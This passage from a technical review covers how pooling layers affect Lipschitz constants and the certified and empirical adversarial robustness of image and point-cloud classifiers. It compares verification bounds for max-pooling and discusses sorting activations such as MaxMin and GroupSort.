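Lébé and colleagues test LipSSD with attacks but do not certify its robustness. The part that predicts box positions has no Lipschitz constraint, and the final step that removes duplicate boxes is the standard one. They compared LipSSD with an ordinary SSD on Pascal VOC, a collection of everyday photographs, after adversarial training (training on attacked images) of both models. Under attacks not used in training, LipSSD scored up to 15 points higher on mAP@50, a standard detection score. This compares two complete designs, so it doesn't isolate the contribution of pooling.

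Pooling matters most to a certificate when the other layers have small Lipschitz constants. In ordinary networks, the weights usually have the largest effect. Avant and Morgansen multiplied the layer constants of a small handwritten-digit classifier whose pools all have constant 1, and got a certified radius of about 0.0005 for one image. Bounding the network's sensitivity only near that image raised the radius to 0.052.

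### Average pooling, subsampling and ℓ2-norm pooling

Average pooling has a smaller ℓ2 Lipschitz constant than max-pooling. If a perturbation changes the k inputs of a window by δ, their average changes by |Σδ_i|/k, which is at most ‖δ‖₂/√k by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2025) use this argument in *Unlocking Noise-Resistant Vision* to derive the constant 1/√k. The bound is reached when every input changes by the same amount. A layer of non-overlapping windows has the same constant. If windows overlap and each input lies in at most m of them, the earlier counting argument gives an upper bound of √(m/k), which is 2/3 for 3×3 windows with stride 2.

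Strided subsampling keeps the value at one fixed position in each window. It has Lipschitz constant 1 in every ℓp norm because it only drops entries. A strided convolution takes weighted sums of neighbouring values before it subsamples, so its constant depends on its weights.

ℓ2-norm pooling has constant 1 in ℓ2 by the triangle inequality. In ℓ∞ its constant is √k. If every entry of a 2×2 window rises from 1 to 1.1, for instance, the output rises from 2 to 2.2.

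The table compares the four layers for non-overlapping 2×2 windows. Its last column shows how backpropagation passes a gradient of size g from an output to the window's inputs.

| Pooling | Constant in ℓ2 | Constant in ℓ∞ | Information lost | Gradient passed back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 1 | 1 | Every value except the largest, and its position | g to the largest entry |
| Average | 1/2 | 1 | Differences within the window | g/4 to each entry, with ℓ2 length g/2 |
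| Subsampling | 1 | 1 | Three of the four values | g to the fixed position |
| ℓ2-norm | 1 | 2 | Signs and arrangement | Proportional to the entries, with ℓ2 length g |

Four layers of 2×2 average pooling shrink the gradient to at most 1/16 of its original length. Multiplying each layer's output by 2 restores the length but raises the layer's Lipschitz constant to 1. ℓ2-norm pooling preserves the length without rescaling, except where all entries in a window are zero and the gradient is undefined. Lébé and colleagues use it only with non-overlapping windows because overlap would change the gradient's length.

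The smaller constant of average pooling is useful only if the pool preserves the differences that the classifier needs. The next table compares a window with one bright pixel, (1, 0, 0, 0), and a uniformly bright window, (1, 1, 1, 1), each with an empty window. It lists the difference in pooled output divided by the layer's ℓ2 constant. If only one of the two inputs is perturbed, the perturbation must have at least this ℓ2 norm to make the outputs equal.

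| | One bright pixel | Uniformly bright window |
|---|---|---|
| Actual ℓ2 distance from the empty window | 1 | 2 |
| Max | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0.25 ÷ 0.5 = 0.5 | 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 |
| Subsampling | 1 or 0, depending on the position | 1 |
| ℓ2-norm | 1 | 2 |

Max-pooling preserves the whole distance for the isolated pixel and half of it for the uniform window. With max-pooling, an attacker can brighten a single pixel of the empty window and get the same output as a uniformly bright one. Average pooling preserves more of the distance for the uniform window than for the isolated pixel. The layer that allows the larger certificate therefore depends on whether the useful features are isolated or spread out.

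ℓ2-norm pooling preserves both distances, but it cannot distinguish (2, 0, 0, 0) from (1, 1, 1, 1), since both have length 2. It is a good default for an ℓ2 certificate when the windows do not overlap and the signs of the values are unimportant. For an ℓ∞ certificate, max-pooling, average pooling and subsampling all have constant 1, and ℓ2-norm pooling adds an avoidable factor of √k.

### Experiments that compare pooling layers

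Average pooling is more robust than max-pooling in most experiments, but the size of the advantage varies widely. The experiments that use adversarial attacks date from 2019 to 2022.

In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2019) compared average pooling, max-pooling and strided layers on CIFAR-10. They trained 20 networks of each design. Each network had six convolutions, with a non-overlapping 2×2 reduction after every second one. The three designs had nearly the same accuracy on clean images, but the networks with average pooling were the most robust.

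The advantage was smaller than their theory predicted. For randomly initialized networks, they prove that average pools over a₁, …, a_n inputs reduce the gradient by a factor of √(a₁ ⋯ a_n), which is 8 for three 2×2 pools. After training, the gradients of these networks were about ten times larger than predicted because the other layers had restored much of the sensitivity that the pools removed.

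Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness from Feature Maps of Convolutional Layers*, changed only the last pooling layer of a ResNet18, which reduces each feature map to one number before classification. They trained with TRADES, a form of adversarial training, and attacked CIFAR-10 images with 20 steps of PGD, changing each colour value by at most 8/255. They also varied the size of the final feature map by changing the strides of earlier layers.

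| Final map | Clean accuracy, average | Clean accuracy, max | Accuracy under attack, average | Accuracy under attack, max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2×2 | 78.5% | 79.4% | 49.1% | 47.3% |
| 4×4 (standard) | 82.6% | 81.5% | 53.5% | 53.3% |
| 8×8 | 84.1% | 81.1% | 55.4% | 52.9% |
| 16×16 | 82.7% | 78.6% | 55.0% | 50.2% |

At the standard size, the choice of pooling layer made almost no difference under attack. At 16×16, accuracy under attack was 4.8 points higher with average pooling than with max-pooling. Much of that lead comes from better accuracy on clean images. At 8×8, for example, the attack left 65.8% of the correct predictions intact with average pooling and 65.2% with max-pooling.

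A stronger attack might also change the comparison. AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks, reduced the accuracy of the 8×8 network with average pooling to 51.2%, 4.1 points below the PGD result. That drop is larger than the gap between average pooling and max-pooling at this size. A small vision transformer showed a similar pattern under PGD. Average pooling led max-pooling by 1.1 points with standard patches and by 4.2 points with patches half as wide, which produce larger feature maps.

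One result appears to favour max-pooling, but it does not compare max-pooling with average pooling. Matoba, Dimitriadis and Fleuret (2022), in *The Theoretical Expressiveness of Maxpooling*, ask how well ReLU layers can replace a maximum. For two inputs the replacement is exact:

max(a, b) = (ReLU(a − b) + ReLU(b − a) + a + b)/2.

Larger windows require several layers of pairwise maxima, and constructions that need less computation are only approximate. In a short experiment, networks with max-pooling were more robust than networks with a ReLU approximation of it. The attack was FGSM, which takes a single gradient step, so this result is weak evidence about worst-case robustness. Matoba and colleagues call the finding preliminary.

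A newer comparison by Kim and colleagues uses random Gaussian noise instead of adversarial perturbations. They replaced the max-pool near the input of a ResNet-50 with average pooling or subsampling and trained each version on five image collections. Average pooling had the highest mean accuracy on noisy test images in all five. On aircraft photographs it reached 43.1%, against 27.3% for max-pooling and 24.7% for subsampling. On bird photographs its lead over max-pooling was only 0.7 points, less than the variation between training runs.

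Average pooling sometimes slightly lowered accuracy on clean images. In ResNet-50-D, a related network, it lowered accuracy on car photographs from 84.8% to 83.2% and raised accuracy under noise only from 54.8% to 55.3%.

### Pooling over whole point clouds

The differences are larger in classifiers for 3D point clouds, which are unordered sets of points on an object's surface. These networks compute features for each point and then pool each feature over all points, often more than a thousand. Sun, Koenig and colleagues (2020), in *On Adversarial Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Classification under Adaptive Attacks*, tested three fixed pools in three adversarially trained networks. The data were computer models of objects in 40 categories, with coordinates between −1 and 1. The attack used 200 PGD steps and could move each coordinate by up to 0.05.

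| Pooling | ℓ2 constant for 1,024 points | PointNet, clean | PointNet, attacked | DeepSets, attacked | DSS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 32 | 76.3% | 25.1% | 24.8% | 25.3% |
| Max | 1 | 80.5% | 16.1% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| Median | At most 1 | 84.6% | 7.5% | 11.0% | 9.3% |

The sum has by far the largest constant but was the most robust of the three in every network. The median was the least robust, although it had the best accuracy on clean data. A median resists large changes to a minority of its inputs, but this attack could move every point slightly and shift most of the features together.

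Sun and colleagues also designed DeepSym, which sorts the values of each feature across the points and passes the sorted list through trainable layers. In PointNet it reached 47.0% accuracy under attack, 28.5 points above the max-pooling baseline for that experiment. They attribute the improvement to the flexibility of a trainable pool. It does not come from a small Lipschitz constant, because although sorting has constant 1, the trainable layers after it can have a much larger one.

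### Why constants and measured robustness can disagree

One reason is that other layers can compensate for a pool's constant. Dividing the sum over 1,024 points by 1,024 gives the average and reduces the ℓ2 constant from 32 to 1/32. If the next layer's weights are then multiplied by 1,024, the network computes the same function as before, so its robustness and overall Lipschitz constant are unchanged. The large gradients that Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured after training are consistent with a partial version of this effect.

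The comparison also depends on the norm. Xu and colleagues and Sun and colleagues both limited the change to each input value separately, which is an ℓ∞ constraint. Max-pooling and average pooling both have Lipschitz constant 1 in ℓ∞, so the smaller ℓ2 constant of average pooling is no reason to expect an advantage in these tests.

Averaging reduces independent random noise but may not reduce a deliberate perturbation. Suppose the four values in a window are equal and each receives independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The noise partly cancels in the average, which has a standard deviation of σ/2. The maximum selects the value with the most positive noise, so it is too high by about 1.03σ on average. An ℓ∞ attacker can instead raise all four values by the same amount, which raises both the average and the maximum by that amount.

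Xu and colleagues use a calculation of the first kind to explain why large feature maps help. It assumes that the changes at different positions are independent and have mean zero, and they acknowledge that independence is hard to satisfy in practice. Their measurements under adversarial attack support average pooling on large maps more directly than the calculation does.

A Lipschitz constant describes the worst input and perturbation direction, which may be rare. A 3×3 max-pool with stride 1 multiplies an ℓ2 distance by 3 only if the perturbation is concentrated on entries that are the largest in all nine of their windows. If neighbouring windows take their maxima from different entries, the layer may not increase the distance at all. A certificate based on the global constant must allow for the worst case at every image, while an attack shows the effect of particular perturbations on the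 test images.

For a network without certificates, average pooling before the classifier is a reasonable first choice when the final feature map is large. For small maps, the evidence does not clearly favor one pooling layer over another. A comparison on the intended network should use the same training procedure for each pooling layer, a strong iterative attack in the relevant norm, and several training runs.

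## Certifying a trained network through its max-pooling layers

Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants seldom gives a useful certificate for an ordinary trained network, because the product is too large. Bound propagation can often certify a larger radius because it considers only the inputs near one image. To propagate bounds, a program called a verifier starts from the set of allowed perturbations and computes lower and upper bounds on every value in the network, layer by layer. If the lower bound on the predicted class's score is above the upper bound on every other score, no perturbation in the set changes the prediction.

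Max-pooling needs its own rule in this calculation. Interval bounds take the least computation, linear bounds take more and are tighter, and exact verification considers every input to the pool that could be the largest. A small network shows how they differ. One pixel changes by t, which lies between −1 and 1. The first layer computes x1 = 1 + t and x2 = 0.75 − 0.25t, a max-pool returns y = max(x1, x2), and the next layer computes z = y − x1. The true range of z is 0 to 1, because z is 0 whenever x1 is the larger value and reaches its maximum of 1 at t = −1.

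### Interval bounds

The interval rule needs only the range of each input. If every input x_i of a window lies between l_i and u_i, the maximum lies between the largest l_i and the largest u_i. Here x1 is in [0, 2] and x2 is in [0.5, 1], so y is in [0.5, 2].

This range is exact for a single window whose inputs vary independently, because the maximum reaches the lower end when all inputs are at their lower bounds and the upper end when all are at their upper bounds.

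The inputs of a pool inside a network rarely vary independently. In the example, x1 is lowest when t = −1 and x2 when t = 1, so the smallest value y can take is 0.8, not 0.5. The error grows in the next layer, where subtracting the range of x1 from the range of y gives −1.5 to 2 for z, which is 3.5 times as wide as the true range. This calculation does not use the constraint that y is never smaller than x1. In a deep network such errors accumulate, and the final ranges of the class scores usually overlap even for tiny perturbations.

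### Linear bounds

Linear bounds keep some of the dependence between values. The verifier bounds each nonlinear operation above and below by linear functions of its inputs, then substitutes these bounds backwards through the layers until it has a bound in terms of the pixels.

The lower bound is easy, because the maximum is at least as large as any single input. The upper bound takes more work. Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula that they call MaxLin. Let u_i be the largest upper bound in the window and u_j the second largest. If l_i ≥ u_j, input i is always the largest and the pool simply returns x_i. Otherwise,

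max(x_1, …, x_n) ≤ (u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i) + u_j.

The right-hand side is a straight line in x_i that rises from u_j at x_i = l_i to u_i at x_i = u_i. It is never below u_j, so it is at least as large as every other input. It is also never below x_i, because it starts above l_i and ends at u_i. The bound therefore holds whichever input is largest.

In the example, i = 1 and the slope is (2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = 0.5, so

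max(x1, x2) ≤ 0.5·x1 + 1.

Substituting backwards gives z ≤ 0.5·x1 + 1 − x1 = 1 − 0.5·x1 = 0.5 − 0.5t, which is at most 1. For the lower bound, MaxLin uses the input whose range has the highest midpoint, here x1, so y ≥ x1 and z ≥ 0. The resulting range of 0 to 1 is exact.

In a full network, the result is an upper bound A·x + B for each score, with a similar lower bound. Over all inputs within ℓp distance ε of the image x₀, the upper bound is at most

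A·x₀ + B + ε‖A‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The same method therefore covers ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations. To find the certified radius, Xiao and colleagues try a value of ε, raise it if the certificate succeeds or lower it if it fails, and repeat this 15 times.

### Comparing the upper bounds

DeepPoly, a verifier from 2019, uses the constant u_i as its upper bound and the input with the largest l_i as its lower bound. In the example this gives −1.5 ≤ z ≤ 2, no better than intervals. Xiao, Bai and colleagues (2022) proposed Ti-Lin in *Certifying Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks with Tight Linear Approximation*. Ti-Lin chooses the upper bound with the smallest average gap above the maximum, using a formula that depends on the order of all the lower and upper bounds in the window. In the example, its upper bound is 0.75·x1 + x2.

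The table compares these bounds over the whole rectangle of possible values of x1 and x2.

| Upper bound on max(x1, x2) | Average value | Highest value |
|---|---|---|
| The maximum itself | 1.15 | 2 |
| Intervals and DeepPoly: 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Ti-Lin: 0.75·x1 + x2 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| MaxLin: 0.5·x1 + 1 | 1.5 | 2 |

The Ti-Lin and MaxLin bounds are two planes that together form the tightest concave upper bound on the maximum. Keeping both would be more precise, but back-substitution takes the least computation with a single plane. Whenever no input is certain to be the largest, both planes have height (u_i + u_j)/2 at the centre of the rectangle, and therefore the same average height. MaxLin is therefore as tight as Ti-Lin by Ti-Lin's own criterion. Its advantage is that it never rises above u_i, the largest value the pool can return, whereas Ti-Lin's bound can.

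Xiao and colleagues also state that MaxLin has the smallest possible average gap for a ReLU followed by a max-pool. The printed proof does not establish the claim, because it factors ½ out of a linear bound as if the bound had no constant term. The support for MaxLin comes from its smaller peak and from experiments.

### Certified radii and running times

Xiao and colleagues tested the competing bounds for max-pooling in the same verifier, changing nothing else. The table gives average certified ℓ∞ radii for some of their networks, with pixel values between 0 and 1. CNN-Cert is the verifier's original rule. MNIST contains handwritten digits, and Tiny ImageNet contains 64×64 photographs in 200 classes.

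| Network | CNN-Cert | Ti-Lin | MaxLin | MaxLin time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet with ReLU | 0.0120 | 0.0186 | 0.0209 | 10 seconds |
| MNIST, 5-layer CNN | 0.0129 | 0.0182 | 0.0271 | 8 minutes |
| CIFAR-10, 8-layer CNN | 0.00056 | 0.00070 | 0.00085 | 38 minutes |
| Tiny ImageNet, 7-layer CNN | 0.00077 | 0.00123 | 0.00128 | 3 hours |

The three rules take about the same time. MaxLin's radius is 49% larger than Ti-Lin's on the 5-layer MNIST network but only 4% larger on Tiny ImageNet. Each figure is an average over ten images, so small differences between networks mean little.

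The sizes of the radii matter more than the percentages. All the CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet radii are smaller than one brightness level in an 8-bit image (1/255, or about 0.0039), so they do not cover even a one-level change. None of these networks was trained for certification, and a better rule for max-pooling cannot make up for that.

A second comparison was with 3DCertify, a verifier that computes several candidate planes and keeps one. MaxLin's radius was 40% larger on a small MNIST network and between 1% and 6% larger on nine others. On the remaining network, LeNet with sigmoid activations, its radius was 1.4% smaller, but its speedup was the largest, a factor of 5.13. MaxLin is faster because it computes the plane directly from the two largest upper bounds and one lower bound.

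### Splitting on the largest input

Max-pooling is linear once the verifier fixes which input in each window is the largest, so exact verification treats each possibility as a separate case. In the example, x1 is the larger input when t ≥ −0.2, and then z = 0. When t < −0.2, z = x2 − x1 = −0.25 − 1.25t, which increases from 0 to 1 as t falls to −1. Together, the two cases give the exact range of z, which is [0, 1].

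Exact verification is difficult because of the number of cases. Any of the w inputs in a window can be the maximum, so N windows have up to w^N combinations. A single 12×12 feature map with non-overlapping 2×2 windows has 36 windows and up to 4³⁶ combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹. Each ReLU can double that number. Exact verification is NP-complete even for fully connected ReLU networks, so no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

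Interval bounds can remove many of these cases. If the upper bound u_i is below the largest lower bound in the window, input i cannot be the maximum. With a small perturbation, most windows may have only one candidate left. If ten of the 36 windows still have two candidates each and the rest have one, 2^10 = 1,024 combinations remain.

Branch-and-bound verifiers combine splitting with linear bounds. They first try to certify the whole perturbation set. If that fails, they split it on one undecided ReLU or window, compute tighter bounds for each part, and continue only with the parts that remain uncertified. They stop when they have certified every part, found an adversarial example, or run out of time.

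A verifier that supports only ReLUs can handle max-pooling by using the identity max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). This identity is exact, but the linear bounds on the result depend on the bounds for ReLU. In the example, the usual ReLU bound gives max(x1, x2) ≤ 0.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 + 0.6, and the right-hand side has a maximum of 2.2. A 2×2 window needs three such ReLUs, which have up to eight on/off patterns, although only four inputs could be the maximum.

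Verifiers differ in their support for max-pooling. Marabou, an exact verifier, handles it in networks whose other layers are piecewise linear, but not in networks with sigmoid or tanh activations. In 2021 the bound-propagation library LiRPA did not support max-pooling. By 2024, Xiao and colleagues could run α,β-CROWN, which won the verification competition VNN-COMP from 2021 to 2023, on a network with max-pooling. Even when a tool supports max-pooling, its bounds may still be loose, so both support and tightness are worth checking in the version a user intends to run.

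In that test, on 100 CIFAR-10 images with ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.0007 to 0.0011, MaxLin certified up to 9.1% more images than α,β-CROWN and the branch-and-bound verifier MN-BaB. It was up to 96 times faster than α,β-CROWN and 14 times faster than MN-BaB. An exact search that runs to completion certifies every image that is robust at the tested radius, so the two searches must have stopped early or left some operations unsplit. Linear bounds did better under a time limit on this one network, but the result does not show that they are more precise than a complete search.

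### Lipschitz bounds from semidefinite programming

A verifier has to repeat bound propagation for every image, but a bound on the network's global Lipschitz constant is computed once and applies to all images. Semidefinite programming can make this bound much tighter than the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants.

LipSDP, the method from 2019 on which later work builds, describes each activation by an inequality. If the input of a ReLU changes by a and its output by b, then b(a − b) ≥ 0, because the slope of ReLU is always between 0 and 1. LipSDP multiplies each neuron's inequality by a non-negative weight and adds them up. It then searches for the weights that prove

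‖change in output‖₂² ≤ ρ · ‖change in input‖₂²

with the smallest possible ρ. The Lipschitz constant is at most √ρ. The search is a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices that solvers can handle in polynomial time.

MaxMin does not fit this scheme directly, because each of its outputs depends on two inputs. One way around this is to write it with two ReLUs:

max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), min(x1, x2) = x2 − ReLU(x2 − x1).

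*Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) shows that LipSDP then returns ρ = 2, which gives a Lipschitz bound of √2, although the true constant of MaxMin is 1.

The excess arises because LipSDP treats the two ReLUs as unrelated. If x1 rises by 1 and x2 stays the same, the inequalities allow the first ReLU to rise by 1 and the second to fall by 1. The maximum and minimum then both rise by 1, and the output vector moves by √2. The actual ReLUs cannot both change by 1, because their inputs x1 − x2 and x2 − x1 are opposites. The maximum and minimum always add up to x1 + x2, so together they can rise by only 1.

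Pauli and colleagues therefore replace the ReLU inequalities with constraints encoding that sorting never increases ℓ2 distance and preserves the sum of each group. These constraints recover the Lipschitz constant of 1 for MaxMin and also work for GroupSort with larger groups. The table compares the resulting bounds for MaxMin networks trained on MNIST. The first column of numbers gives the largest gradient norm in 200,000 random samples, a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant.

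| Network | Sampled lower bound | Dedicated constraints | Product of layer norms | ReLU rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 16 units | 21.0 | 22.6 | 23.5 | 23.9 |
| 5 layers, 64 units | 232 | 387 | 521 | 623 |
| 8 layers, 64 units | 258 | 722 | 1,241 | 1,684 |
| 18 layers, 128 units | 536 | 24,271 | 74,167 | Not reported |

The dedicated constraints give the smallest upper bound on all four networks that have another bound for comparison. The rewriting gives a looser bound than multiplying the layer norms, and on the 8-layer network it took 1,426 seconds, compared with 116 for the dedicated constraints. The improved bounds are still large. With a constant of 722, an output margin of 10 certifies an ℓ2 radius of only about 0.01. For the 18-layer network, the upper bound is 45 times the sampled lower bound, so it may be far above the true constant.

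The same kind of program can include max-pooling. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2022) introduced constraints for non-overlapping max-pools and average pools over one-dimensional signals. *Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (Pauli, Gramlich and Allgöwer, 2024) extended the approach to images with a method called GLipSDP, which bounds a weighted squared distance between two signals as they pass through each layer. The weights are found by solving the program. A max-pool with Lipschitz constant μ can multiply the squared distance in each channel by at most μ². For the 3×3 pool with stride 1, whose constant is 3, that factor is 9.

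Max-pooling also restricts the program's weights. GLipSDP allows only a separate weight for each channel next to a max-pool, which can make the bound looser. Weights that link channels are valid for average pooling because it applies the same linear operation to every channel. They no longer give a valid bound for max-pooling, since it can take its maximum from a different position in each channel.

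Of the methods that Pauli and colleagues compared, GLipSDP gave the smallest upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of LeNet-5, a small image classifier with pooling layers. GLipSDP replaces one large constraint on the whole network with a smaller constraint for each layer, and the solver must satisfy them all together. Pauli and colleagues prove that this division does not loosen the bound for fully connected networks. For convolutional networks, treating a finite image as part of an infinite signal can loosen it.

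For ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbations, *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Pintore and Després, 2024) gives a bound that takes much less computation. The method replaces every weight with its absolute value, multiplies the weight matrices, and takes the norm of the result. For fully connected networks with ReLU or similar activations, this bound is never larger than the product of the layer norms, and it can be much smaller. In the earlier example of two layers that undo each other, the product of norms is 4 and this bound is 1.

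### Pooling over point clouds

The choice of rule matters most when a pool has many inputs. The point-cloud classifier PointNet, for example, normally takes the maximum of each feature over the entire cloud. *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models* (Lorenz, Ruoss et al., 2021) presents 3DCertify, the first verifier for such networks.

3DCertify starts with one case for each input, in which that input is the largest. Certifying every case separately would take too long, so it computes the convex hull of all the cases, the smallest convex set that contains them. It then keeps the upper plane with the lowest peak. With two inputs, this is the same plane that MaxLin's formula gives. The computation needed for the hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify pools groups of up to ten values and then pools the results. For example, with 16 values it takes the maximum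 of each half and then the maximum of the two.

Lorenz and colleagues tested this rule on rotations of up to 3° in either direction, using the same 100 objects throughout. With 64 points per object, 3DCertify certified 93.5% of the correctly classified objects, compared with 91.3% using DeepPoly's constant bound. With 256 points the figures were 66.7% and 51.1%, and with 1,024 points they were 37.1% and 28.1%. Both rules lose precision as the pool grows, but the constant bound loses more.

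MaxLin later improved on these results for small independent movements of the points. With 64 points per object and each coordinate free to move by up to 0.005, it certified 47.7% of objects, compared with 40.7% for 3DCertify, 36.0% for Ti-Lin and 32.6% for DeepPoly. MaxLin took 37 seconds per object, and 3DCertify took 96. With 128 points, Ti-Lin certified 2.3% of objects, while DeepPoly's constant certified 4.5%. This is consistent with Ti-Lin's higher peak, but the experiment did not isolate the cause. With 256 points, no rule certified more than 4.5%.

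Average pooling avoids this problem because it is linear. Its linear upper and lower bounds both equal the average itself, so the pool adds no error however many points it covers. A single plane cannot match max-pooling when the largest point changes with the input.

This gives average pooling an advantage after adversarial training but not after interval-based training, in which the network propagates intervals for every training example and learns to classify correctly even in the worst case the intervals allow. Lorenz and colleagues compared max and average pooling with coordinate changes of up to 0.01. "Certified" is the share of correctly classified objects.

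| Training | Pooling | Accuracy, 64 points | Certified, 64 points | Accuracy, 256 points | Certified, 256 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Max | 85.7% | 0% | 86.1% | 0% |
| Ordinary | Average | 81.9% | 0% | 84.0% | 0% |
| Adversarial | Max | 84.4% | 22.2% | 85.6% | 3.2% |
| Adversarial | Average | 80.1% | 47.7% | 80.7% | 43.7% |
| Interval-based | Max | 77.6% | 91.4% | 79.1% | 84.7% |
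| Interval-based | Average | 72.7% | 85.3% | 72.6% | 76.7% |

After adversarial training, average pooling does much better than max-pooling in certification, especially with 256 points. After interval-based training, max-pooling does better in both accuracy and certification. Lorenz and colleagues attribute the reversal to intervals being less precise for average pooling.

However, the interval rule is exact for both average and max pooling of a single feature whose inputs vary independently, so the difference probably comes from the relations between features. Every average depends on all the points, so moving the points to raise one average may lower another, and the averages cannot all reach their upper bounds together. Different maxima often depend on different points, which can move independently. The intervals therefore describe the possible combinations more accurately for max pooling,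 and less of the training effort goes to combinations that cannot occur.

Max-pooling with interval-based training also works for larger clouds. With 2,048 points per cloud, the network reached 77.4% accuracy, and Lorenz and colleagues certified 94.9% of the objects it classified correctly. Changing the training helps far more than any of the tighter pooling rules, but it lowers accuracy by about eight percentage points on 64-point clouds. If the network can be retrained, interval-based training is therefore worth considering before a more elaborate verifier. If the weights cannot change, MaxLin is a sensible first choice, with splitting reserved for the images it fails to certify.

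## Building networks from sorting layers for Euclidean perturbations

A network whose layers all have Lipschitz constant 1 in ℓ2 needs no verifier, because its certified radius follows from the margin. But it is hard to make the margin large. In a two-class network where the sign of a single score F decides the class, the certified radius is |F(x)| if F is 1-Lipschitz. This equals the true distance to the decision boundary only if F has slope 1 along the entire shortest path from the boundary to x. If the slope is 1/2, the certified radius is only half the distance.

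A plain ReLU network made of 1-Lipschitz layers cannot have slope 1 everywhere unless it is linear. Networks with sorting activations can.

### Why ReLU networks lose slope

The absolute value |x| has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with weights (1, −1) in the first layer and (1, 1) in the second. Both weight vectors have length √2. Dividing each by √2 gives both layers Lipschitz constant 1, but the output is then |x|/2. For every x, at least one of the two units outputs zero, so its weights don't affect the output.

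Changing the weights does not solve the problem. Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2019), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, prove that a ReLU network with one output must be linear if every weight matrix has ℓ2 constant at most 1 and the gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. The proof follows the gradient backwards from the output. No layer can lengthen it, so for its final length to be 1, no layer may shorten it. ReLU multiplies each entry by 0 or 1, and a zero shortens the gradient unless that entry was already zero. Every unit that affects the output must therefore be active for almost every input, which makes its ReLU the identity. Applying this argument to each layer in turn shows that the whole network is linear. The theorem covers every activation that acts on single entries, never decreases and has slope at most 1, including tanh.

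Anil and colleagues saw the same conflict in training. They limited ReLU networks for handwritten digits to a Lipschitz constant of 10, but the steepest gradient they observed was closer to 8. With tight limits, up to about 10% of the units were active on all the training data and so contributed no nonlinearity.

### How MaxMin and GroupSort preserve the gradient

MaxMin and GroupSort reorder entries without discarding any, so their Jacobian is a permutation matrix, which preserves the gradient's Euclidean norm. For example, MaxMin maps (x, 0) to (ReLU(x), −ReLU(−x)), keeping the negative part that ReLU would drop.

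The next table shows a forward and backward pass through one layer. Its weight matrix W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). W is orthogonal, so it preserves the length of every vector. The input is (1, 2), and the gradient from later layers is (3, 4), with length 5.

| Step | MaxMin | ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| After multiplying the input by W | (−1, 2) | (−1, 2) |
| Output of the activation | (2, −1) | (0, 2) |
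| Gradient after passing back through the activation | (4, 3) | (0, 4) |
| Gradient at the layer's input | (4.8, −1.4) | (3.2, 2.4) |
| Length of that gradient | 5 | 4 |

If ten ReLU layers each reduced the gradient norm by a fifth, 11% of it would remain, whereas ten MaxMin layers with orthogonal weights would preserve all of it.

MaxMin is still nonlinear, because it maps both (−1, 2) and (2, −1) to (2, −1). It folds the plane along the line where the two entries are equal. Points on the same side of the fold stay the same distance apart, and points on opposite sides move closer together. One fold is enough to compute the absolute value. Multiplying a scalar x by the unit vector (1/√2, −1/√2), applying MaxMin and taking the inner product with the same unit vector gives |x|.

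Anil and colleagues tested how closely trained networks approach slope 1 when the target is a high-dimensional cone. A perfect fit scores 1. FullSort is GroupSort with the whole layer as one group.

| Activation | 128 inputs, 3 layers | 128 inputs, 7 layers | 512 inputs, 3 layers | 512 inputs, 7 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| MaxMin | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
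| FullSort | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

FullSort did best on this target, but Anil and colleagues found that it was often harder to train than MaxMin. The two are equally expressive in principle. A FullSort layer can reproduce MaxMin by adding a different large constant to each pair, so that the pairs do not mix, and subtracting the constants afterwards. MaxMin layers can sort a whole vector through repeated swaps.

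For a network to preserve the gradient, its weight matrices must preserve it as well as its activation. Dividing a matrix by its largest singular value makes it 1-Lipschitz, but the smaller singular values still shorten the gradient. Anil and colleagues compared this normalization with orthogonal weights by training 1-Lipschitz networks to separate real digits from generated ones. A higher score meant a larger difference between the network's average outputs on the two sets. MaxMin scored 1.36 with normalized weights and 2.16 with orthogonal ones, while ReLU scored 0.95 and 1.40. Starting from ReLU with normalized weights, changing only the activation or only the weights gave less than half the gain of changing both.

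They used the Björck iteration to make the weights orthogonal. Each step replaces a matrix A by A(3I − AᵀA)/2, which changes each singular value s to s(3 − s²)/2, so a value of 0.5 goes to 0.69, 0.87 and 0.98 in three steps. If all singular values start at or below 1, they never exceed 1. Stopping early therefore shrinks gradients somewhat but keeps the certificate valid, apart from rounding errors.

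### What these networks can approximate

Preserving the gradient does not by itself show that sorting networks can represent every useful function. Anil and colleagues prove that MaxMin networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output, to any accuracy, on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For ℓ2 perturbations the theorem requires that

- each row of the first weight matrix has Euclidean length at most 1, and
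- in every later matrix, the absolute weights in each row sum to at most 1.

The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem. A family of 1-Lipschitz functions can approximate all the others if it contains the maximum and minimum of any two of its members and can match any two values that the Lipschitz condition allows at two points. A linear function can match the two values. Running two networks side by side and applying MaxMin to their outputs gives their maximum and minimum.

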